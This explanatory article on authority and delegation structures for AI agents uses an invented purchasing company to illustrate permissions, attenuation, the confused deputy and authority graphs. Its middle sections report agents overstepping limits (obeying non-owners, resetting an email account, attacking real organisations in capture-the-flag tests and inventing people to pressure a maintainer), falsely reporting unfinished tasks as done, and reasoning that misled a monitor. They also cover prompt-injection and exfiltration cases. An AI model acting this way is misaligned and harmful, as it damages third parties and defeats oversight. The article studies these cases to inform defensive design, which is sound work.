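# Authority and delegation structures for autonomous AI systems: who may set policy, grant permissions and create agents

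## Principals, permissions and delegation: the basic terms

An authority structure for AI agents determines who may write the agents' rules, who may give an agent more permissions, which agents may create other agents, and where each party's authority ends. It is set out in an organisation's rules and the software that applies them, outside the AI model. Most of its vocabulary comes from access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource.

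*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". A payroll program follows steps that a programmer wrote, so an administrator can work out which files it needs and authorise access to those. An agent receives a goal and chooses the steps as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant preparing a report from company records, which it can either process locally or send to a hosted analysis service. Both plans may produce a good report, but the second discloses the records to an outside party. An agent needs a plan for which it holds every required permission, but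 whoever sets its permissions usually does so before anyone knows what the plan will be.

This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to apply it when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. (NIST has since published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors.) *Overlaying Governance* (2026) goes further, arguing that because agents discover tools and other agents while running, designers cannot fix the system's boundary in advance or feasibly list every allowed operation.

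Companies have always faced some of this uncertainty, since nobody can list everything an employee will do either. But an employee who has both the access and the formal right to do something may still hold back, because it seems wrong in the circumstances or because a manager ought to see it first. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), that safeguard does not transfer directly to software. A model can learn to stop and ask, but whether a company should rely on it to do so is a separate question.

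### A company with a purchasing agent

This section illustrates the terms with an invented company. Its finance director limits spending by AI agents to $10,000 a month in total and $2,000 per purchase. A security engineer runs the permission system, which stores these limits and checks orders against them. Dana, an employee, delegates her buying to a purchasing agent, which may use two ordering agents to place the orders. The supplier has its own agent, which quotes prices and accepts orders.

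A *principal* is a person, organisation, service or agent that can hold authority or act under it. Dana, the supplier and the purchasing agent are all principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the principal "the unit of accountability". This is a good reason to make the agent a principal in its own right, because if it logs in as Dana, its actions will be recorded as Dana's.

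*Authority* covers the resources a principal has a right to use and the effects it has a right to produce. Writers on governance often call what the principal is technically able to do its *capability*. The purchasing agent could use the company's card number to buy a $5,000 printer, but it has no authority to do so. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, point out that rules, professional norms and the knowledge that they will have to answer for their actions separate what people are able to do from what they are authorised to do. In automated systems, explicit controls have to make that separation. Good performance doesn't confer authority, so the agent's order would be unauthorised even if the printer were a bargain.

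A permission system divides authority into *permissions*, each of which allows one operation on one kind of resource, such as placing orders with approved suppliers. A *policy* is the set of rules that determine which principals may do what, and under which conditions. The director's two limits are part of the company's policy, as would be a rule that agents may buy only from approved suppliers.

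### Passing authority on

A *grant* is an act by which one principal gives part of its authority to another under stated conditions. For example, Dana might grant her purchasing agent the right to buy office supplies until the end of the month. She can do this in two ways. Under *delegation*, the agent acts on her behalf but keeps its own identity, so the order log reads "purchasing agent, for Dana". Under *impersonation*, the agent acts with her identity, so the log reads "Dana". *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one access token for another, makes the same distinction and describes an impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights it has received. It adds that a system can restrict impersonation in scope and time, even to a single use. Impersonation therefore need not give the agent more power than delegation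 would, but it makes it harder to find out later whether Dana or the agent placed an order.

*Attenuation* is the rule that a principal may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Dana can give her agent a limit of $500 per purchase but not $3,000. The same rule applies when the agent delegates to a *sub-agent*, meaning an agent that another agent creates or commissions to do part of its task, as with the two ordering agents. Under the scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent that delegates a sub-task may pass on only the resources that sub-task requires. The scheme also includes "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions a delegator may grant. An agent may therefore have the right to buy paper without the right to let another agent buy it.

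Attenuation limits each delegation separately, so it doesn't cap what several agents can do together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Dana's purchasing agent could similarly give each of its two ordering agents $6,000 for the month. Each would have less than the original $10,000, but together they could spend $12,000. To prevent this, someone has to keep a shared count of what the agents buy or spend.

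*Elevation* is a grant that gives an agent more permission than it had at the start of the task, for example a limit of $2,500 for one urgent repair. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, by an authorised person or process, that allows one operation or enlarges a grant. Elevation often depends on an approval, but an approval may also release an order that the existing grant already covers, subject to confirmation. A permission, by contrast, is in the policy before the agent asks for anything.

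Users blur permission and approval. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let participants write standing rules for an agent. For most rules they chose "ask", which sent the decisions back to them while the agent was running, and they then approved many actions that lay outside their original requests. Yan concludes that advance rules help only when they settle decisions that matter. In the invented company, a rule such as "above $2,000, ask Dana" looks like the director's limit, but its effect depends on how carefully Dana checks each request, and Dana may check less carefully on a busy afternoon.

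### Where the checks happen

A *trust boundary* is a line where the receiving side has to check authority, identity or data again. There is one between the company and its supplier. When the supplier's agent sends a revised quotation, the company has to establish who sent it and what the sender is allowed to change. There can also be boundaries within a single task. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so an agent allowed to read Dana's budget may still have no right to show it to the supplier.

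An *enforcement point* is a component outside the model that blocks or allows an action according to policy, such as a payment service that rejects any order above $2,000. A *model-level control* works through the model's own behaviour, using training, written principles or a prompt instruction such as never to spend more than $2,000. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) sorts permission systems for agents partly by this distinction. At one end are systems with no known enforcement mechanism, which rely entirely on the agent's best effort to comply. Others use a second AI as a guardrail, whose verdict can differ from one run to the next. Still others have an AI turn the user's policy into enforcement code before the agent acts. The guardrail doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it sits outside the agent but depends on a model's behaviour.

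An *authority graph* maps these arrangements. Its points are principals and resources, and its links record who granted what to whom and who may change those links. In the company, one link would run from Dana to the purchasing agent, and two more would run from the purchasing agent to the ordering agents.

### Four ways to write a permission

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role and assigns principals to it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a Manager, who has access to different objects from an Analyst. The company could create a "purchaser" role and put both Dana and her agent in it. Roles are easy to manage centrally, but they work poorly for decisions that involve several factors at once. If the right to order also depends on the amount, the supplier and the time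 of month, the administrator ends up creating a narrow role for each combination, a problem Hu and colleagues call "role explosion".

Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to characteristics of the requester, the resource and the circumstances. In a hospital example from Hu and colleagues, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients, and a newly hired nurse gains access without anyone rewriting the rule. The director's limits can be written as such a rule. If *s* is what agents have already spent this month and *a* is the amount of the new order, the order may go through only if *a* ≤ $2,000 and *s* + *a* ≤ $10,000. The rule can cover agents that did not exist when the director approved it. It also gives power to whoever maintains the attributes. An employee who can mark a supplier as "approved" can make payments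 to that supplier possible without changing the policy.

Relationship-based access control derives permissions from recorded relations between principals and objects. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system, the best-known large system of this kind. Its basic entry has the form "user U has relation R to object O", where a group can replace the user. One relation can also be derived from another, so that a document inherits the viewers of its folder. At the time of the paper, the system held more than two trillion access lists and answered millions of checks a second. For the company, the entries might record that Dana belongs to the purchasing team and that the team may order from a certain supplier. Delegation is easy to add, because "acts for Dana" is another relation. However, the result of a check may depend on a long chain of entries, and an administrator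 who changes one of them may not see all the effects.

Capabilities are the alternative to all three. A capability here is an unforgeable token that carries a right, which differs from the word's meaning in writing on governance. (Hu and colleagues use it for a pair of an operation and an object.) Saltzer and Schroeder compare a capability to a ticket, which proves that whoever presents it may have access to the object named on it. For example, the purchasing agent could give an ordering agent a token good for one order of up to $500 from one supplier, and the system that takes the order would check the token without looking up who the ordering agent is. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove formally that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different, so the choice between them is more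 than a matter of notation.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the classic argument for capabilities with a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, the right to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

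No part of the system had malfunctioned. The user had no right to the billing file but the compiler did, and by naming that file the user caused the compiler to use its own right. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file.

The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output in that directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. Tymshare added a way for programs to "switch hats" between their two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two. A stricter access list does not help much either. If the statistics file is the only file in the directory that the compiler can write to, the billing file is safe, but a user can name the statistics file as the place for debugging output and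 damage it. Under Hardy's capability solution, the compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user must supply a token for the place where the debugging output should go. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for it and so cannot send the output there.

Dana's purchasing agent could easily end up in the compiler's position. Suppose the finance department gives it the right to update the supplier register so that it can record deliveries. The supplier's agent then sends a quotation with a line asking the recipient to replace the bank account on file. If the purchasing agent follows the line, it uses its own right to make a change that the supplier has no right to make, and the company's next payment goes to the new account. To address this, Zhou and Zhang separate information that helps an agent choose within its grant from a decision that enlarges the grant, so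 a document may supply facts without gaining any authority by entering the agent's context.

An agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. It reads whole messages, in which instructions and facts are the same kind of text, while the compiler took only a file name from its user. Capabilities would still help, because the supplier could not hand over a token that it does not have. But if the agent already holds a token for the register, a message can mislead it into using that token when it shouldn't. It is safer for the company not to give that token to an agent that reads suppliers' mail.

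### What the company has to decide

The finance director, the security engineer and Dana each control part of the arrangement, and the limits of $10,000 and $2,000 do not settle where the authority of each one stops. The company has four questions to answer:

1. Who sets policy? The director chooses the limits, but the engineer is able to change them in the permission system.
2. Who elevates? When a necessary purchase costs $2,400, Dana wants it, the director owns the limit, and the agent is the one asking.
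3. Who creates agents? The purchasing agent may use two ordering agents, and on a busy day a third would be convenient.
4. Where do the trust boundaries lie? One separates the company from the supplier's agent. The company has to decide whether another separates the purchasing agent from the ordering agents, which read what suppliers send them.

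## Why the structure of authority is said to come before controls on the model

The invented company could leave its four questions unanswered and rely on the model. It would pick a well-trained model, write the director's limits into the prompt, tell it to ignore instructions from suppliers, and let the agent buy. The argument against relying on the model in this way has four steps, which do not all lead to the same conclusion.

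### The argument in four steps

A model cannot refuse an unauthorised instruction unless somebody has decided who is authorised. Suppose Dana tells the purchasing agent to treat $2,500 as its new limit, and an hour later the security engineer tells it to go back to $2,000. Whether either of them may change the limit depends on the company's own rules, which a model does not learn from general training. If the company has never decided, even a perfectly obedient model can only guess. This applies only to refusals that depend on who is asking, since a model can refuse to write malware for anyone.

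Model-level controls also work only some of the time. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes training, system prompts and classifiers as probabilistic because they shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do. An enforcement point can be deterministic. For example, a payment service that checks each order against a $2,000 limit applies the same rule every time, however persuasive the message that led to the order.

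The same article splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which engineers call the "blast radius". If a failure has probability *p* and causes a loss of *D*, the expected loss is *p* × *D*. Better training lowers *p*. A limit outside the model puts a ceiling *C* on *D*, so the expected loss is at most *p* × *C*, and the actual loss is at most *C* even if everyone has badly underestimated *p*. The director's monthly limit is such a ceiling. The agents cannot spend more than $10,000 a month, whether the cause is a misread request, a deceptive supplier or a model with aims of its own. The limit caps only spending, though, and a leaked budget could cost the company more. In comments to NIST, Anthropic (2026) makes the same point about access, noting that if a model falls for an attack, the failure is the same whether it is in a sandbox (a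 closed-off computing environment) with few tools or has wide access to files and stored credentials, but the consequences differ.

Finally, accountability requires a record of who granted what to whom, because the model's own account is weak evidence of whether a person authorized an action. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes a spectrum of agent identities. At one end, an agent has its own account for a single job. At the other, an employee sits at the keyboard and answers for whatever the agent does. In between, an agent uses a person's identity in systems that person is not watching, which makes accountability ambiguous.

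### Three meanings of "before"

The claim that the structure of authority comes before controls on the model may mean that the controls make no sense without the structure, that a company should build the structure first, or that a company should spend more on it than on the controls. People can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The need to settle who is authorised supports the claim that the structure of authority logically comes before controls on the model. However, settling this takes only a decision, not software, so a one-page memo from the finance director would be enough. The company does not have to make every such decision itself, because a model's developer can supply a default order of authority, as several have.

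Deterministic checks and caps on damage are reasons to build the structure of authority first. An agent with a card number can do harm on its first day, and a spending limit added in its second month leaves the first month uncovered. Records also need to be set up early, because if everyone shared one login in March, nobody can reconstruct in June who approved what. Anthropic's engineers accordingly advise others to "design for containment at the environment layer first" and to steer the model's behaviour after that. This order applies to the company that deploys the agent, which should set up containment before the agent goes live, long after the developer has finished training the model.

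None of the four steps shows that the structure should get more money or staff. Once the payment service enforces the $10,000 limit, a second service enforcing the same limit adds little, and a model that makes fewer bad purchases may save more. Anthropic reports that containment has taken more of its engineering effort than supervision of what agents do, and that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment. This evidence comes from one company, and another company's weakest point may be elsewhere.

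### Orders of authority written for models

The alternative is to teach the model itself whom to obey. The most detailed example here is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and shapes their training, although Anthropic notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users. *Understanding Principals*, an online edition of the relevant chapter, gives Anthropic "the highest level of authority" and ties that authority to the company's official decision-making processes, which outside factors such as regulation can influence. Anthropic may also issue guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice or tool use. The model should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never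 conflict with the constitution as a whole.

OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, and Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, are the same kind of document for those companies' models.

Such a document is itself a structure of authority, so the model-level approach still depends on the first step of the argument, but the developer makes the decision. The developer's answer only partly helps the invented company. The company is the operator, Dana is a user, and the supplier's agent is neither, which is enough for a model to treat a supplier's "please update our bank details" with suspicion. But the finance director and the security engineer both speak for the operator, so ranking operators above users doesn't settle which of the two may raise a spending limit.

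The ranking is also less definite than a permission system would need. In an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany objects that the section on Anthropic's guidelines is brief and abstract, and that it leaves unclear which sources the guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another. He also asks how a model's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who examine the company critically. A developer could fairly reply that it wrote the document to guide judgement, which a model needs when no rule fits. But relying on judgement makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the model followed the ranking in a given case.

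### How reliably models follow such orders

Several measurements from 2026 bear on this, each testing one part of the behaviour. Most come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

At a minimum, an order of authority requires the model to ignore instructions from people who are not in it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, tests whether the model does this. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The single-attempt figure is excellent, but the other matters more to a company whose agent reads suppliers' mail all day, because an attacker can keep sending messages.

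Anthropic also measured the performance of auto mode, a feature of its programming agent Claude Code in which a second model reviews the agent's proposed actions before they run. The reviewer caught about 83% of "overeager" actions and wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless ones. If a similar reviewer checked the purchasing agent's orders before they reached the payment service and missed the same share, 17 of 100 improper $2,000 orders would get through, costing $34,000. If the director's monthly limit also applied, the loss would stop at $10,000.

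A model can follow the order of authority correctly and still do harm. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher posing as a helpful correspondent persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. This did not violate the order of authority, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic's engineers say that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and they conclude that only a boundary in the environment, such as a block on the outgoing connection, would have stopped the theft.

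The results on asking for help are more encouraging. Anthropic told NIST that it trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain what the user wants, and that Claude did so on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. The company cautions that Claude may not always stop at the right moments. Stopping also helps only if the agent then asks the right person.

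### Agents that obeyed people who did not own them

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week study in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tested six agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and communicated by email and on the chat service Discord. An agent's owner was the person who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

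The paper presents eleven case studies. In some, agents complied with non-owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions on their own machines. In others, people impersonated someone else, unsafe practices spread between agents, or an outsider gained partial control of a system. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not.

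One case shows why it matters whom an agent asks for approval. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked the researcher to confirm. She did, and the agent cut itself off from its owner's mail system without properly checking that the secret was gone. Developers work hard to make agents pause before drastic steps, but pausing protected nobody here because the person who gave approval had no authority to give it.

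The study does not estimate how often such failures occur. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that they exist, for which one example is enough. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to their channels. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line and could rewrite their own instructions. Newer models have since superseded both models in the study.

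The study therefore adds only a narrow point to the priority argument. The researchers had settled who owned each agent, so the logical requirement was met. They then relied on the model to treat owners differently from others, and sometimes it did not. The study had no comparison group of agents with tight permissions, so it cannot show how many of the failures a permission system would have prevented. Still, it is hard to see how the email case could have happened if resetting the account had required the owner's password.

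### Incidents that came to light in July and August 2026

More serious evidence came from tests that went wrong between January and July 2026, though the failures only came to light that summer. All the tests involved "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. To see what the models could do, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

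Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

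Anthropic's explanation changed over the following six weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model is not disposed to act as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from August 31, blames both. The company found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew the milder interpretation. The company wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff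 for a separate investigation.

For the September assessment, investigators reran the incidents from various points with altered evidence. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

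In a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

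These events support the priority argument in two respects. First, Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Second, none of the prompts in those incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. They contained a false statement about capability ("you have no internet access") where they needed a statement about authority. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to specify what is in and out of scope and to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that doing so would have changed the behaviour of at least one of the models.

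They also count against a simple version of the argument. Anthropic had relied on a single layer outside the model, and it failed because people had set it up wrongly. An isolated network gives deterministic protection only if somebody has checked that it is isolated. A clearer statement of scope might not have been enough with Mythos 5 either. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and that the alignment failures need a separate investigation.

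Some outside checks share the model's weaknesses. Anthropic tested whether its after-the-fact monitoring, in which another model reads the record of an agent's work, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. An agent's reasoning cannot mislead a payment service that reads only the amount and the payee.

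### What containment stopped and what it missed

Anthropic's article on containment, which appeared before any of these incidents came to light, describes how the company limits agents in three products. Claude Code at first asked the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox, and permission requests fell by 84%. In the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within its workspace but has no network access by default. In Claude Cowork, a product for office work, code runs in a virtual machine because the typical user cannot judge whether a command is safe. Code that Claude runs in the ordinary chat product stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little harm but cannot access the user's files.

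The article describes a failure in Cowork, which allowed connections only to an approved list of internet addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's documents to that service under an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list. The engineers write that the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though the data left. They had thought of the list as a set of safe places, but in effect it gave the agent access to every function available at each address. The repaired version allows only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

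The invented company could make the same mistake. If its payment service checks that a supplier is on the approved list but not which bank account the money goes to, a fraudster who changes the account number will pass the check and get paid every time, because a deterministic check repeats its author's errors consistently.

### Objections and replies

A permission cannot specify what an operation is for. The director's rule allows any order under $2,000 from an approved supplier, including 300 staplers for an office of twelve. The company can add conditions on categories and quantities, but eventually a purchase will meet every condition and still make no sense. Defenders of the priority argument can accept this, because they claim that the limits should be in place first. Within those limits, they too rely on the model's judgement or on a person who looks at the orders. A company with excellent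 permissions and a careless model will therefore still waste money, though no more than $10,000 a month.

An agent can also do harm, which is worse than waste, without exceeding its permissions. Anthropic gives three examples in its comments to NIST. An agent asked to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person may delete both groups when the user meant only the overlap. An agent without access to email may pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. And an agent barred from the personnel system may work out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters that it is allowed to read. No attacker is involved, and nothing has malfunctioned. The usual remedy is to grant fewer permissions. Clinton recommends removing the dangerous operation from the agent's tools, so that an agent can draft emails but not send them. This would prevent the calendar workaround if the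 agent did not need to edit the calendar. It would do little to protect the salaries, because each document is harmless by itself and the harm comes from combining them. Better training may not settle such cases either, because whether a workaround is resourceful or unwelcome often depends on context that the agent cannot see, as Anthropic points out.

Clinton describes an agent at his own company that became able to do more while its permissions stayed the same. The agent helped with technical emergencies and could read logs, post messages in Slack (a workplace chat service) and draft reports. In November 2025 his team replaced its model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an emergency the agent then found the cause of the problem and, with no human present, asked another agent, which had access to the code, to write a repair. A person reviewed the repair before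 it went live, so no harm resulted. Clinton takes the episode as proof that controls on access hold even when behaviour changes, and the human review did hold. But the first agent had also obtained something its own permissions did not include by asking an agent that had it, so its list of permissions did not show everything it could bring about.

Tight rules also prevent useful work. Anthropic argues that if every action needed human approval, the person might as well do the task directly. The company sells agents and has an interest in light rules, but its point holds, since the $2,000 limit that stops a foolish purchase also stops the $2,400 repair. *Zero risk isn't the job* adds that when security staff refuse too often, employees connect agents to company systems without telling them, and those agents have no monitoring and usually no off switch. Defenders of tight rules can point to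 Claude Code, where a firm outer boundary allowed Anthropic to drop most individual permission requests. But such a boundary can also hide what an agent does, as when the virtual machine around Cowork kept customers' own security software from monitoring the agent inside.

The remaining objection is that no single layer is enough, and on this the two sides nearly agree. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment where it runs, and warns that a weakness in any of the other three can undermine a well-trained model. In its September assessment, Anthropic also insists that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail, and describes a case in which the company gave this too little weight. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained two versions, one of which had practised on tasks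 with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. Anthropic released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct. No spending limit or sandbox would have corrected the mistake, and a company that buys its model from a developer has no say in such a choice, which is one more reason for it to settle the limits it does control.

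## Drawing the authority graph

Before the invented company can settle its limits, somebody has to find out which grants are in force, and no single place lists them all. The director's limits are in the permission system, Dana's delegation is in her purchasing agent's settings, and the purchasing agent brought in the two ordering agents. Once all the grants are on one authority graph, a reader can work out whether an agent may take a particular action, and by whose authority.

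### Building the graph

Drawing the graph starts with a list of principals and resources. The principals are the finance director, the security engineer, Dana, the purchasing agent, ordering agents A and B, and the supplier with its own agent. The resources include the account for ordering office supplies, the supplier register and Dana's budget. Next to each resource, the company should write the effects a principal could cause with it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) recommends describing authority by its effects, such as money spent or data disclosed to a named recipient, because permission to use an email tool doesn't specify which message may be sent to whom.

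The links come next, and Wei and Xiong's definition of a grant is a good checklist for what to write on each one. It includes the issuer, the recipient, the task, the allowed effects, any obligations to meet first, the sources that may fill in open details, the conditions of validity (such as time, budget and how far the recipient may delegate) and a version number. Each link should also show who may change it. The engineer, for example, is outside the chain that leads to an order but can alter every link in it.

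Only grants count as links in the authority graph. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the delegation graph from a second graph that records where information came from and where it may go. A revised quotation from the supplier's agent adds a link only to the information graph.

The last step is to mark the root, the principal from which each chain starts. *ResidualAuth* (2026) uses a separate graph for each right. The root holds every right by convention, and any other principal holds a right only if a path of links leads to it from the root. In the ordering example, the director is the root, with Dana and the three purchasing and ordering agents below. Each of these four could receive the right from any of the other four principals, which makes 16 possible links, but the company draws only four.

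Surapani and colleagues instead place the root with the human user, whom they treat as the source of legitimate authority. That suits a person who sends an agent shopping with her own money. But Dana is spending the company's money, so her chain has to go back one step further, to the director.

The ordering graph then looks like this:

| From | To | What the link covers | Limits per order and per month | Expiry | Further delegation |
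|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Dana | Office supplies from approved suppliers, ordered through agents | $2,000 and $10,000 | None | Two steps |
| Dana | Purchasing agent | The same | $2,000 and $10,000 | End of the month | One step |
| Purchasing agent | Ordering agent A | Paper and toner | $1,600 and $6,000 | Friday evening | None |
| Purchasing agent | Ordering agent B | Kitchen supplies | $500 and $4,000 | End of the month | None |

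### Attenuation as a formal rule

Every row in the table is at least as narrow as the row that feeds it. Wei and Xiong turn this into a test. Let *C* be the set of effects a grant allows, *O* its obligations, *X* its limits on which sources may fill in details, and Δ its conditions of validity. A new grant, marked with a prime, properly attenuates its parent if

*C*′ ⊆ *C*,  *O* ⊆ *O*′,  *X* ⊆ *X*′  and  Δ′ ⇒ Δ.

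The new grant may allow only effects that the parent grant allows. It must keep all the parent's obligations and restrictions, may add more, and is valid only while the parent's conditions hold. If Dana requires a written quotation before each order, the purchasing agent cannot drop that requirement when it delegates to ordering agent A.

Wei and Xiong prove from this that no chain of delegations, however long, can permit an effect outside the root grant, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. The result holds only if an enforcement point verifies each grant and can evaluate its terms. A credential labelled "purchasing" would not be enough, because the payment service could not determine from the label that agent A has a $1,600 limit.

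A whole path can be tested in the same way. According to *Agent-ZTA* (2026), the authority an agent holds through a path lies within the intersection of the scopes of all its links:

*D* ⊆ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₖ.

For a spending limit, the intersection is the smallest limit on the path. The limits on Agent A's path are $2,000, $2,000 and $1,600, so Agent A's limit is $1,600.

Other scopes are harder to compare. "Toner from any approved supplier" is neither narrower nor wider than "any office supplies from Smith's". Both cover toner from Smith's, but a program that compares them as text will not find this overlap. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, therefore requires each application to define how its scopes compare. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes the task easier by splitting a grant into purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and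 remaining depth, and comparing each separately. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may create a helper to format the summary for the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address to the helper's destinations, the system rejects the grant before the helper starts work.

Attenuation does not stop several delegates from overspending together, so *AOS* also requires that the budgets of delegations running at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left. The shares of $6,000 and $4,000 in the table meet this limit exactly, which leaves the purchasing agent nothing to spend directly. This does not matter if it always buys through the ordering agents.

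Systems apply attenuation at different points. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a central service compares the new scope with the old one before it signs a delegation, and agents cannot sign their own. *AGENTCAP* (2026) treats a request for wider authority as malformed. It also rechecks the whole chain, from the last agent back to the root, when an agent uses its grant. Checking at creation catches mistakes early but cannot detect that a link was withdrawn later, so the company also needs the check at the time of use.

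### A graph of decision rights

Sempf (2026), in *Authority Graph Formalisation*, an article for system designers, draws a different kind of graph, in which each point is a decision right. A principal with three rights would appear as the holder of three points. Each right has an identifier, a scope, rules for delegation, conditions for ending, and a record of its origin. The scope states what kind of decision the right covers, what it applies to, under which circumstances, and up to what limit. A program must be able to tell whether an action falls within the scope without asking a person.

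Four kinds of link connect the units:

- Delegation links pass authority on and may only narrow it.
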